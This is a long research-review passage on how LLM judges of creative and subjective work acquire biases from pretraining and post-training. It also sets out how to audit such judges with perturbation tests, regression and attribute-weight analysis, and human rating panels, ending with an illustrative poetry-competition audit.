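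The researchers measured 32 cognitive biases by comparing each model's answers to a neutral question and a slightly altered one. In the test for anchoring, for example, the neutral question asks what share of a budget to allocate to some purpose. The altered one first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. A model gets a positive score if it gives a higher figure than it did for the neutral question. Each model's 32 scores form its bias vector, and the researchers checked which models had similar vectors.

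Models clustered more closely by base model than by fine-tuning data. On the belief test, most of the OLMo models kept a negative score and most of the T5 models kept a positive one, whichever data they were fine-tuned on. This suggests that the base models had different biases before fine-tuning.

"Grouped better" doesn't mean that the base model explains most of the differences. One of the measures that Itzhak and colleagues report, the Calinski-Harabasz index, compares the spread between groups with the spread within them. For two groups and n models, it implies that the grouping explains this share of the total spread:

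share explained = index / (index + n − 2)

If the index covers the 12 models, these are the shares. The second column uses one score per bias, and the third uses separate scores for 6,000 scenarios.

| Models grouped by | 32 bias scores | 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning data | 14% | 13% |
| Random assignment | 10% | 10% |

Beyond what random groups would explain, the base model accounts for two to three times as much of the spread in bias scores as the fine-tuning data does. Most of the spread comes from neither, and part of it is chance. Even when the researchers repeated a model's original fine-tuning three times and averaged the runs, the bias scores correlated with the original finished model's at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

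The comparison may also overstate the base model's influence. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters during fine-tuning, which may have limited what the example answers could change. They found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral released by other developers, although those versions weren't trained with matched settings.

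These tests resemble judging in that they show whether an irrelevant cue changes an answer. A judge prone to anchoring might score a poem higher after reading that another critic gave it nine out of ten. But the scenarios are logic puzzles and business decisions, and the neutral question provides a baseline that taste lacks. If a model prefers rhyming couplets, no neutral version of the poem can show how much it should like them. The experiment supports the claim that base models differ in how irrelevant details affect their answers, but it doesn't measure which works they like.

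### When fine-tuning changes a model's values

Fine-tuning had large effects in other experiments. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion at many points during post-training, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of artificial tasks and answers, raised the neutral share by 1 point and the supportive share by 15.

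The new model probably learned its neutrality from GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers in WildChat and tended to avoid taking sides, rather than from the people in WildChat. A judge could learn to prefer inoffensive stories the same way, even if no reader had expressed that preference.

Preference training on standard data then changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues explain that the preferred and rejected answers in such data express nearly the same values, so the labels provide little signal for changing a stance. One algorithm, however, raised support on climate change by 27 points. Preference training could also change a model's stance substantially when the researchers built data in which the two answers took different positions.

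These results are compatible with those of Itzhak's team, because Bhatia's team varied the data for each base model and didn't set out to measure how much the base model contributes. Plausibly, a base model's leanings survive when post-training examples have little bearing on them and change when the examples consistently favor one view. A typical post-training set probably contains few examples that consistently favor one view of, say, free verse. If so, pretraining could shape a judge's taste in poetry more than its stance on immigration, but none of these experiments tested that.

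The training method matters as well. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, mixed the opinions of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, in proportions from 0% to 100% and trained three base models on the mixtures. They used only survey questions on which the groups' most common answers differed. They then counted how often a model's answer matched each group:

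agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

A model that reproduced a 70–30 mixture would score 0.7. When the models answered directly, every training method pushed the score further towards the majority on the questions covered in training. The same happened when the researchers compared full probability distributions, so the effect didn't come just from counting only the top answer. Reasoning before answering largely removed the exaggeration. A model that answers directly can therefore give the majority in its training data more than a proportional share, which a simple average would not do.

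Liu and colleagues also tried to remove a preference that a model had already learned. A second round of training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate example answers restored equal agreement with both groups when the new examples were roughly balanced. Direct preference optimization on balanced data barely changed the model's preference. A strongly one-sided model returned to equal agreement only when most of the new preferences favoured the other group. A fair sample of preferences may therefore not be enough for developers to correct an inherited bias.

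### One model followed through its training

A third design compares versions of the same model from successive stages of training. Nik Khah and Bahreini used two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers had released the base model and the version after each stage of post-training. The stages were supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and, for OLMo-2 only, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each version wrote very short stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family.

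The researchers asked whether training that makes a model write more predictably also makes it reward predictable writing. They used an outside base model to measure predictability as the average surprise per token in nats, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. Stories from the trained OLMo-2 versions were 7% to 9% less surprising than stories from their base model, and stories from the trained Zephyr versions were 24% to 25% less surprising than stories from theirs. For Zephyr, perplexity fell from about 8.2 to 4.9.

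For each judge, they then fitted this equation to its verdicts on pairs of stories x and y:

p(x wins) = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (ln length of x − ln length of y)

A negative b means the judge prefers the more predictable story when length is held constant. If training taught judges to reward predictability, b should become more negative at later stages. When asked which story was better, OLMo-2 went from a b of −0.057 to −0.069, a change that amounts to about half a percentage point on an average pair. Zephyr moved in the opposite direction, from 0.024 to 0.076.

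With only ten prompts, a larger change could have gone unnoticed. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the growth in the preference was 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed most. OLMo-2's base judge already favored predictable stories by about 2.6 points on an average pair, so the data can't rule out that training doubled this preference. But they make a large shift unlikely, at least in these two families.

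The direction of the remaining preference is uncertain because each pair compared stories from two training stages, and stories from later stages are more predictable. A judge that prefers later stories for some other reason would appear to prefer predictability. To avoid this problem, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to have one model write pairs of stories that differed only in predictability. Asking the model for an improbable story didn't make the result less predictable. Raising the temperature, a setting that gives unlikely words a better chance, made the stories less predictable but also damaged them. For example, a map in one story shows a river that, according to the next line, hasn't existed for centuries.

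The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six of the pairs. A finished judge that marks down surprising text may therefore be responding to incoherence that a human reader would also dislike. To show that a judge prefers familiar text, an experiment needs surprising stories that are also good.

### What post-training did to the judges

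Other biases changed more than the preference for predictable writing. The table expresses c, the coefficient for length, as the percentage-point change in a story's probability of winning when its length doubles.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | +0.3 | −4.8 |
| OLMo-2, final | +7.5 | −11.0 |
| Zephyr, base | +8.4 | +4.9 |
| Zephyr, final | +14.0 | +12.1 |

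Length mattered more after training in every case, but not always in the same direction. The final OLMo-2 judge tended to judge longer stories as more creative but shorter ones as better, possibly because the researchers cut stories off at 220 tokens. The longest stories often ended mid-sentence as a result, which might make them seem worse but no less creative.

The order of the stories also had more effect on the judges as training continued after pretraining. Under the "creative" question, the average difference between a judge's probabilities in the two orders rose from 0.15 to 0.37 for OLMo-2 and from 0.15 to 0.21 for Zephyr, although it didn't rise at every stage. The base model alone therefore can't account for these increases.

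The most surprising result came from a basic check in which the researchers paired intact stories with copies whose words they had shuffled. The table shows how often each judge preferred the intact story.

| Judge | Asked which is "more creative" | Asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after supervised fine-tuning | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after preference training | 47% | 98% |
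| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after supervised fine-tuning | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, final | 40% | 98% |

Every trained judge failed on the word "creative", but every judge passed on "better". The trained OLMo-2 judges mostly answered "A" whichever story came first. After supervised fine-tuning, Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, perhaps because it had come to treat "creative" as meaning "unusual". The "better" question contained a grammatical slip ("The more better response"), but the two judges retested with correct wording still passed.

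Scrambled text is an extreme case, and the same judges gave varied verdicts on real stories. Still, a developer who asked one of these models to rank stories by creativity would get confident answers that might have nothing to do with creativity. Human readers don't prefer scrambled stories, so an average of human taste can't explain this failure. The judges in both families are small, and larger ones may not fail this way.

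### Typicality bias in human preferences

Human preference data offer another possible source of a taste for predictable text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to favour text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward that people's ratings express as

r = true quality + α × ln p_base(answer) + noise

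where p_base is the probability that a base model gives the answer. A positive α means that people prefer the more typical of two equally good answers.

To estimate α, the researchers compared overall helpfulness ratings within 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers from the HelpSteer dataset, using only pairs whose two answers human raters had scored as equally correct. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another, each with a margin of 0.07. Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, so part of α may reflect clarity rather than familiarity.

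If a model trains on such a reward, the typicality term multiplies the base model's own preferences. In the notation used for the implicit reward, the ideal result is

p_new(answer) ∝ p_base(answer)^(1 + αβ) × e^(β × true quality)

Suppose a base model writes a rhyming goldfish poem 60% of the time and an equally good free-verse one 40% of the time. The trained model writes the rhyming poem 69% of the time if αβ is 1, and 88% of the time if αβ is 4. *Verbalized Sampling* therefore describes typicality as a tiebreaker, and ties in quality are common in creative writing. The HelpSteer estimate shows the likely direction of this effect but not its size, because it uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is many times larger in magnitude.

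On this account, preference training should make judges favour predictable text too, but Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign of it. The timing of the changes in their models may explain part of this. The models' text became less surprising to an outside reader almost entirely during supervised fine-tuning, before they had seen any preference data, so biased human preferences at the later stage can't have caused that part of the fall. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that variety falls at different stages in different model families, and that some models end up too varied rather than too uniform.

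Training may also affect writing and judging differently. When Zhang and colleagues asked post-trained models for several answers with a probability for each, rather than a single answer, the models' creative writing became 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, so much of the base model's range was still available after post-training. If post-training mainly changes which answer a model gives first, the model's judgments of other people's stories could stay much the same.

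A reward model differs because it is trained directly on preference labels. If raters favour typical text, an accurate reward model will too, and more data of the same kind won't remove the bias. This bias would come from human taste, unlike the failure on the word "creative".

### From the base model to the documents behind it

Reward models trained from Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models on identical preferences differed by more than random variation. They should have agreed if the base models all encoded the same human average of the values that these word lists measure, so at most one of the base models could match that average.

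This disagreement is evidence against the idea that any well-trained judge will track the general human average, but it doesn't show what the models track instead. Meta and Google may have used different mixtures of text, in which case each model could reflect a different group of writers. The cause could also be how each company filtered its data or designed its model. The models may still have much in common. In the earlier study by Christian's team, the choice of base model accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in how differently reward models ranked tokens.

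Even a clear effect of the base model doesn't show which documents caused it, and counting words in the training data is an unreliable way to find them. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models with prompts such as "Write a story". At least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "lighthouse" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88% of the stories. The name "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in contemporary novels, but it was rare in the pretraining data of OLMo 3, the only one of the four models whose pretraining data are public.

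The eleven words were somewhat more common in OLMo 3's post-training data, but even there only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of them. The share was 3% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8% in the preference data and 11% in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steered the model away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the lighthouse stories as a safe choice. They haven't tested this by retraining the model without those stories. They also studied writing rather than judging, but their figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model simply reproduces what is most common in its data.

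Researchers have to change the training documents and train again to identify which ones cause a bias. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind by Tice and colleagues, who added texts about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to pretraining. The resulting models behaved well or badly to match the texts, and the difference persisted through post-training. An equivalent test for taste would pretrain two models on the same text, but with online comments on fan fiction removed for one of them. Both models would then go through the same post-training and judge the same stories.

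Such a test would need to measure the result in more than one way. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) varied only the last stretch of pretraining and then measured how readily the models agreed with a user's stated views. Which model agreed most depended on whether agreement was measured from raw probabilities, probabilities in a chat format or written replies. A difference in literary taste that appeared under only one of these methods would be weak evidence that the missing comments had caused it.

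## How to audit a judge of subjective work

Most people who use a model judge can't retrain it, but they can test it. Some tests need few or no new human ratings. The auditor can change an irrelevant detail and see whether the verdict changes, or use many past verdicts to work out which qualities the judge rewards. Other tests compare the judge's verdicts with people's. An audit needs both kinds of test, because a judge can be consistent and still have the wrong taste, or agree with a panel for the wrong reasons.

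### Changing a detail that should not matter

A perturbation test changes one feature that should not affect the verdict, either in the work or in the prompt around it, and checks whether the verdict changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang et al., 2025) automates such tests for 12 kinds of bias in a framework called CALM. The judge first compares two answers. Another model then edits one answer or the instructions, for example by padding an answer or inventing a book citation for it, and the judge compares the answers again.

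CALM's robustness rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same after the edit. But a judge can also change its verdict without an edit, because language models choose their words partly at random. Ye and colleagues therefore repeated each comparison unedited to get a consistency rate. The table gives both rates as the percentage of verdicts that changed.

| Judge | No edit | Claim that most people prefer one answer | Invented citation | Order swapped |
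|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | 31% | 34% | 43% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 14% | 36% | 15% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 21% | 21% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9% | 39% | 14% | 17% |

The first column matters as much as the others. GPT-4 Turbo changed 14% of its verdicts with no edit, so the 15% it changed after an invented citation was added is little evidence of bias. These judges date from 2024, so the numbers are a poor guide to current models, but any perturbation test needs the same control. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also found that model judges often disagree with their own earlier ratings.

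Whether a judge is wrong to change its verdict depends on what it is meant to match. A claim that 90% of people prefer one poem shouldn't sway a judge that stands in for expert critics. But if the judge is meant to predict popular taste, the claim is relevant evidence.

Ye and colleagues conclude that bias is stronger on ordinary preference data than on factual questions, perhaps because the answers are closer in quality. Their comparison is weak because they tested different biases on the two kinds of data. The repeated judgments of unedited answers support the idea better, because judges changed 3% or less of their verdicts on the factual pairs and 8% to 14% on the preference pairs. Two good poems are also likely to be close in quality, so small irrelevant details could decide between them.

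### Separating bias from error

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, object that CALM doesn't separate biases from errors. A judge that misses a mistake in a calculation lacks knowledge or skill, while one that prefers the wrong answer because it sounds confident has a bias. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 biases in four categories: surface features of the writing, cues in the prompt, the order of the answers, and mentions of the writer's gender or race.

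1. They sampled 500 pairs of chatbot answers for each bias from a dataset in which people had marked the better answer.
2. They set the bias against quality. For surface features such as length or confident tone, a model weakened the feature in the better answer and added it to the worse one. For gender and race, they put a phrase such as "I am a woman" before the better answer.
3. Where they had edited the answers, a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the new versions. They kept a pair only if Gemini still agreed with the original human choice.

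Their measure, the bias sensitivity rate, counts only verdicts that were right to begin with:

bias sensitivity rate = verdicts right before the edit and wrong after it / verdicts right before the edit

Among 18 judges, the overall rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a small model fine-tuned for judging. Accuracy on unedited pairs predicted robustness poorly. Two reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B both picked the better answer in about 83% of unedited pairs, but one had a sensitivity rate of 11.4% and the other 23.3%.

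The sensitivity rate has no control like CALM's repeated comparison, so some of it may be due to instability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the edits turned 384 right verdicts wrong and 291 wrong verdicts right, so accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they turned 1,087 right verdicts wrong and 118 wrong verdicts right, and accuracy fell by about 22 points. The net change is better evidence of bias than the rate alone, because random changes in verdict would partly cancel out.

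The filter in the third step removes edits that reversed which answer was better, but it also removes any pair that Gemini misjudged because of the bias. It also favours pairs with a clear winner, while most arguments about taste are about pairs without one.

Unlike CALM's measure, the sensitivity rate also requires a "right" verdict, which for poems exists only after somebody has chosen whose verdict counts. So Zhou and colleagues' objection is stronger for factual questions than for taste. A judge that changes its choice of poem because of an invented citation has a problem whichever poem it chose first.

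### When an edit changes the poem

One of CALM's tests rewrites an answer in an emotional tone. This changed between 20% and 35% of verdicts, and judges tended to mark the emotional version down, most of all when the emotion was fear. Tone shouldn't affect a verdict on arithmetic, but rewriting a poem to sound frightened can make it better or worse, so a changed verdict on a poem isn't necessarily a fault.

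Scientific papers are an easier case because the wording can change while the findings and methods stay the same. *Style over Substance?* (2026) examines model judges that review research. It compares versions of the same paper in native or non-native English, and in a confident or hesitant style. A reviewer rating the research has a reason to give all the versions similar scores.

Some creative tasks allow a similar separation of ideas from wording. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of creativity, took 50 responses by people and language models and had another model reword the human ones in a polished AI style and the AI ones in a casual human style, without changing the ideas. On a scale from 10 to 50, the judge's average score rose by 0.40 for the reworded human responses and by 0.52 for the reworded AI responses. A judge that rewarded AI style should have scored the AI responses lower after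 they were reworded. With only 50 responses, the test could have missed a modest bias, and because a model did all the rewording, the casual versions may still have sounded like AI. The method also works only where the ideas can survive a change of wording, so it doesn't suit poems, since much of their quality is in the wording.

An auditor of a poetry judge has two ways round this. One is to change only what surrounds the poem, such as the order of the entries, the poet's name or a note about earlier prizes. The other is to edit the poem and have people score both versions as well:

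excess change = change in the judge's score − change in readers' average score

If adding a stanza raises the judge's score by 0.8 and the readers' average by 0.7, the judge's response to the stanza mostly matches the readers'. If the readers' average doesn't change, their response can't explain the judge's 0.8 increase. The second method takes more work, but only for the edited poems.

An audit that edits texts to test a judge for bias needs a control edit. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added spelling and punctuation noise to texts without changing their content words, and found that this can distort measurements of bias in model judges. To test for prejudice against dialect, an auditor might therefore compare a dialect version of a poem with a standard English version that has just as many changed words. Results for one judge may not hold for another. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports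 that preferences about length differ between model families, and recommends auditing each model separately.

### Inferring what a judge rewards from its past verdicts

A regression audit uses a large set of existing verdicts to estimate how strongly each measured feature of the works is associated with winning when the other features are held constant. It doesn't require editing the works. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 12,249 pairs of AI-written answers to scientific questions. Researchers had already chosen the better answer in each pair, and four open models then judged the same pairs in both orders.

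Leaving out some detail, the model they fitted is

ln[P(A wins) / P(B wins)] = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + u

Each x is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or number of citations, and each β is that feature's weight. The term u, which makes this a mixed-effects model, accounts for differences between groups of pairs, such as which AI system wrote each answer and what subject the question was about. Without u, a judge that favors one system's answers for their clarity might seem to favor citations just because that system cites a lot.

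Hou and colleagues measured the effect of the number of citations separately from the effect of their variety. Variety is the entropy of the sources, so an answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, and one that cites the same paper four times scores 0. A one-standard-deviation increase in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with human judges and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with model judges. A similar increase in the number of citations lowered the chance of winning by 3.5 points with human judges and by 12.8 points with Skywork-Critic, a model trained for judging. For two of the other models, the number of citations had no clear effect.

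Careless human votes could explain part of the gap, but carelessness should shrink all the human weights by a similar proportion. It can't explain why Skywork-Critic reacted more strongly than people to the number of citations while two other models hardly reacted at all.

A regression can't establish that citations caused the verdicts, because answers with varied sources may also be more thorough in ways that nobody measured. A perturbation test can check whether citations matter by adding sources to an answer, leaving the rest alone, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Auditors can use the regression to choose which features to test this way.

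### Seeing the same qualities but weighting them differently

Two judges may disagree about a poem because they see different things in it or because they value different things. JudgeProfile, the framework by Cao and colleagues, separates these. They had 21 model judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, mostly chatbot answers and summaries, on 87 attributes such as clarity, specificity and humour. Each judge also chose an overall winner. The researchers then estimated how much weight each attribute had in each judge's choices:

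P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇))

Here d records which response has more of an attribute, w is the attribute's weight, and b is any general lean towards A. Suppose two judges both find poem A clearer and poem B more surprising. One weights clarity at 1.0 and surprise at 0.4, so it has a 65% chance of choosing A. The other has these weights reversed, so its chance is 35%.

Cao and colleagues found that this kind of disagreement was common. Two judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, although they all found the same plan more specific.

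Each judge's weights were stable, with a reliability of at least 0.911 between estimates from two halves of the data. The weights of different judges correlated at only 0.609 on average. That correlation was 0.575 when every judge's weights were fitted to the same set of attribute comparisons, so differences in what the judges saw don't explain the gap.

The 85.9% somewhat overstates agreement because it excludes two judges with severe position bias and every comparison where a judge's answer depended on the order of the responses. Agreement also varied by attribute. When judges chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful but only 64.2% on which was more accurate. Nobody has shown that judges would agree as well on whether a poem's imagery is fresh. In a small human study, seven raters also agreed more on attribute comparisons (92.3%) than on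 overall choices (62.1%), but the researchers had hand-picked the 23 cases.

### Whose labels set the new weights

If a judge compares works' attributes well enough but gives weight to the wrong ones, the judge's owner can keep the comparisons and replace the weights. Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to each of their 17 datasets' labels. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The average gain was 3.99 points without one dataset, whose style differences made its labels unusually easy to predict.

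The method needs little data. With 256 labels per dataset, it beat fine-tuning on all four judges the researchers compared. Fine-tuning did better on three of the four when it had all the labels. A competition with a few hundred past decisions probably has enough data for this method but not for fine-tuning.

A higher score on this test means that a judge agrees more with the source of the labels. People supplied the labels in nine of the 17 datasets, AI systems supplied them in two, and the other six used a benchmark's own criteria. These sources have different standards. Wordier responses tended to win in one dataset with AI labels and to lose in one of the benchmarks, so the same procedure would train a judge to favor length in one case and penalize it in the other, and both changes would count as improvements.

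Cao and colleagues acknowledge that better perception can't settle whose standards a judge should follow. A poetry judge would follow editors' standards if its new weights were fitted to editors' decisions, and Reddit users' standards if they were fitted to Reddit votes. Reweighting makes that choice visible, since anyone can read the weights and object to them.

### Choosing the people and how many to ask

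An audit against human ratings begins by choosing the population whose taste the judge should match. If the target is subscribers to a poetry magazine, the raters should be a sample of subscribers, because a convenient panel of website volunteers would only show how well the judge matches those volunteers. The auditor should also record anything that might divide the raters, such as age, first language or how much poetry they read. Asking the judge to answer as a member of a group is no substitute for sampling that group, because models can exaggerate the differences between groups.

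The number of raters an audit needs depends on how much they agree. For short literary texts, the Persian study implied a reliability of about 0.12 to 0.20 for one reader. By the formula for the reliability of an average, a panel would need 36 to 66 readers per text to reach 0.9, and 10 to 18 to reach 0.7. More readers don't make up for too few texts. With only 30 poems, a true correlation of 0.5 between judge and panel could easily be measured as 0.25 or 0.7.

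Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, simulated how such choices affect which judge an auditor selects. Collecting three human ratings per item instead of one helped more than changing any other factor they varied. With one rating per item, yes-or-no decisions about items differed from the whole population's 30% of the time.

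### When more than one answer is acceptable

Auditors usually make each rater pick one option, which hides whether the rater would have accepted another. Guerdan and colleagues compare this forced choice with a response set, in which raters mark every option they find reasonable. They prove that nobody can work out the response sets from forced choices alone unless the options cover every case, for example by including "both".

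In a hypothetical example, two groups of 100 readers choose between poems A and B for a shortlist. In the first group, 60 readers would accept only A and 40 only B. In the second, 20 would accept only A, and the other 80 would accept either and choose at random. If those 80 split evenly, the forced-choice result is 60 to 40 in both groups. But if a judge picks B, 60 readers in the first group would find that choice unacceptable, compared with 20 in the second.

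The problem gets worse if people and models choose differently when both options are acceptable. Suppose the judge also rates both poems acceptable and always picks B in such cases. In the second population, it would match only 40% of readers' choices, although 80% of readers would accept B. An auditor might then replace it with a worse judge that happens to break ties the way people do.

Guerdan and colleagues compared language models' judgments with people's on whether online comments were toxic, and found that which model was the better judge depended on an assumption about the human raters. The data didn't record how many of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several assumptions. When they assumed none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's decisions on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. When they assumed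 40% would have, the figures were 42% and 100%.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* extends the work to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected with forced-choice audits performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. A poetry audit can easily collect response sets by asking readers which poems they would be content to see on the shortlist and letting them mark several or none.

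### When a rating is not a preference

Even a well-chosen rater may have no opinion to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same chatbot exchange more than once. One rater gave an exchange consisting of "Hello" and a friendly greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

The researchers sorted 44 inconsistent cases of this kind into four types. In 25, the rater seemed to have no real attitude, and in 14, the rater seemed to have made up a preference on the spot. Four looked like mistakes with the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the figures don't mean that most ratings lack a real attitude behind them. They also judged the type partly from the subject of the exchange.

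An auditor can repeat some items in a later session, as in the Vienna study, to see which ratings are stable and how much of a panel's disagreement is worth modelling. The auditor can also reword the question, since a reader with a settled view of a poem should give about the same answer to "how good is it?" and "how highly would you rate it?" Neither check reveals that two readers mean different things by "original", because each reader may be consistent, so the auditor has to ask them what they mean.

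Dropping inconsistent raters can change whose taste the panel represents. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful various requests were, the more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is systematic. Some of the pattern may be an effect of the scale, because a person who gives nearly everything 100 can't be very inconsistent. A poetry panel filtered this way might keep the readers with the simplest tastes. It is safer to report the results with and without the filter.

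Stable ratings can be biased too. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models answer in a confident or a cautious style and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers then carefully checked a subset themselves and found that crowdworkers missed more of the errors when the answer sounded confident. A judge that also missed more errors in confident answers would agree with these raters more often, so an audit based on their labels would score it higher. A careful check can expose this bias when the question is factual, but no such check exists for a preference for poems with a confident voice. That preference is an error only if the competition has decided to treat it as one.

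### Why a consensus of judges can keep a shared bias

Human ratings are expensive, so some researchers instead adjust model judges to agree more with each other. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with ten judges, each of which compares answers from ten models. An Elo system, the method used to rank chess players, turns each judge's verdicts into scores. A small neural network learns to bring every judge closer to the average of all ten by adjusting how far each verdict moves the scores. It uses clues such as how closely an answer resembles what the judge itself would have written.

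On 100 prompts that the network hadn't seen in training, the average spread between judges' scores fell by 63.4%, and their average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The improvement makes sense where judges err in different directions, because their errors partly cancel in an average. On one set of prompts, some judges underrated their own answers by up to 38% and others overrated theirs by up to 90%.

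A shared error doesn't cancel. Zhang and colleagues explain their method with a simplified model in which each judge's bias moves part of the way towards the average bias:

new bias = α × old bias + (1 − α) × average bias

Averaging both sides over all the judges shows that the average bias is unchanged. Suppose three judges overrate rhyming poems by 2, 3 and 4 points, and α is 0.25. Their new biases are 2.75, 3 and 3.25. The spread has fallen by three quarters, but the judges still overrate rhyming poems by 3 points on average. If the original biases had been 0, 3 and 6, the judge who started with no bias would now overrate rhyming poems by 2.25 points.

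Zhang and colleagues admit that a bias held by most judges would remain as a "bias average", and that an unusually good judge may get slightly worse. The human rankings show that the method helped. The smaller spread doesn't show this by itself, because the spread would also have shrunk if the judges had converged on a mistake.

### A worked audit of a poetry-competition judge

Suppose the organizers of a competition expect 3,000 poems and want a model judge to choose 300 for a human panel. All figures in this example are illustrative.

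The organizers first state the target, which is to predict the average score that experienced poets would give, because poets used to do the first reading. They take 80 of last year's entries, with names removed and in the usual mix of good and bad. Twenty poets and 60 members of the public, half of whom have a university degree, score every poem from 1 to 10. Everyone scores 20 of the poems again two weeks later. Stating the target determines which results would count against using this judge, but it doesn't rule out any of the three hypotheses about what judges track.

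Next, the organizers estimate the agreement ceiling. The poets' ratings have a shared variance of 0.5, a private variance of 0.9 and an error variance of 0.6. A judge whose scores matched the true average would correlate at √(0.5/2.0) = 0.50 with one poet and at about 0.93 with the average of 20. The model judge's scores, averaged over ten runs, correlate at 0.47 with the average of 20. That would be near the ceiling for one poet, but it is far below the ceiling for the panel. The organizers can therefore rule out that the judge tracks the poets' average taste but scores low because the ratings are noisy.

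They then compare groups, dividing each correlation by its ceiling so that smaller or noisier groups aren't at a disadvantage.

| Readers (illustrative) | Correlation with judge | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 poets | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.51 |
| 60 members of the public | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| 30 with a degree | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 30 without a degree | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.43 |

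A judge that tracked the general average would be about equally close to the two halves of the public. With 80 poems, the gap between 0.60 and 0.40 is roughly two and a half times its standard error, so this first hypothesis looks unlikely, at least for the population these readers came from. The second hypothesis, that the judge tracks the average of some groups, is only partly supported, because a judge that followed only graduates' taste would have a corrected correlation with them close to 1.

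Perturbation tests can reveal other biases. On 200 pairs of poems, the judge changes 4% of its verdicts when the organizers repeat the question, 9% when they swap the order of the poems, and 22% when they add a note about one poet's earlier prizes. Removing such notes from the entries solves that last problem. The organizers also add a competent but unnecessary stanza to 30 poems. The judge's average score rises by 0.8, while no group of readers changes its average by more than 0.2. A mixture of these groups' tastes couldn't produce that rise, which supports the third hypothesis for length, that the judge has a preference no human population shares. If the judge's scores had changed with the readers', the organizers could have ruled out that hypothesis for length.

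To find out how else the judge differs from the poets, the organizers ask the judge and the readers which poem in a pair has more of each quality, then fit a weight to each one.

| Quality (illustrative weights) | Judge | Poets | Public with a degree | Public without a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear meaning | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Surprising images | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Regular rhyme | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
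| Length | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The judge's weights on the first three qualities are close to those of graduates, which fits the group comparison. Its weight on length again matches nobody's, so the second hypothesis can't be the whole explanation. When the organizers replace the judge's weights with the poets', its correlation with the poets' average rises from 0.47 to 0.62 on poems left out of the fitting. They then repeat the perturbation tests, because the reweighted judge is a new judge.

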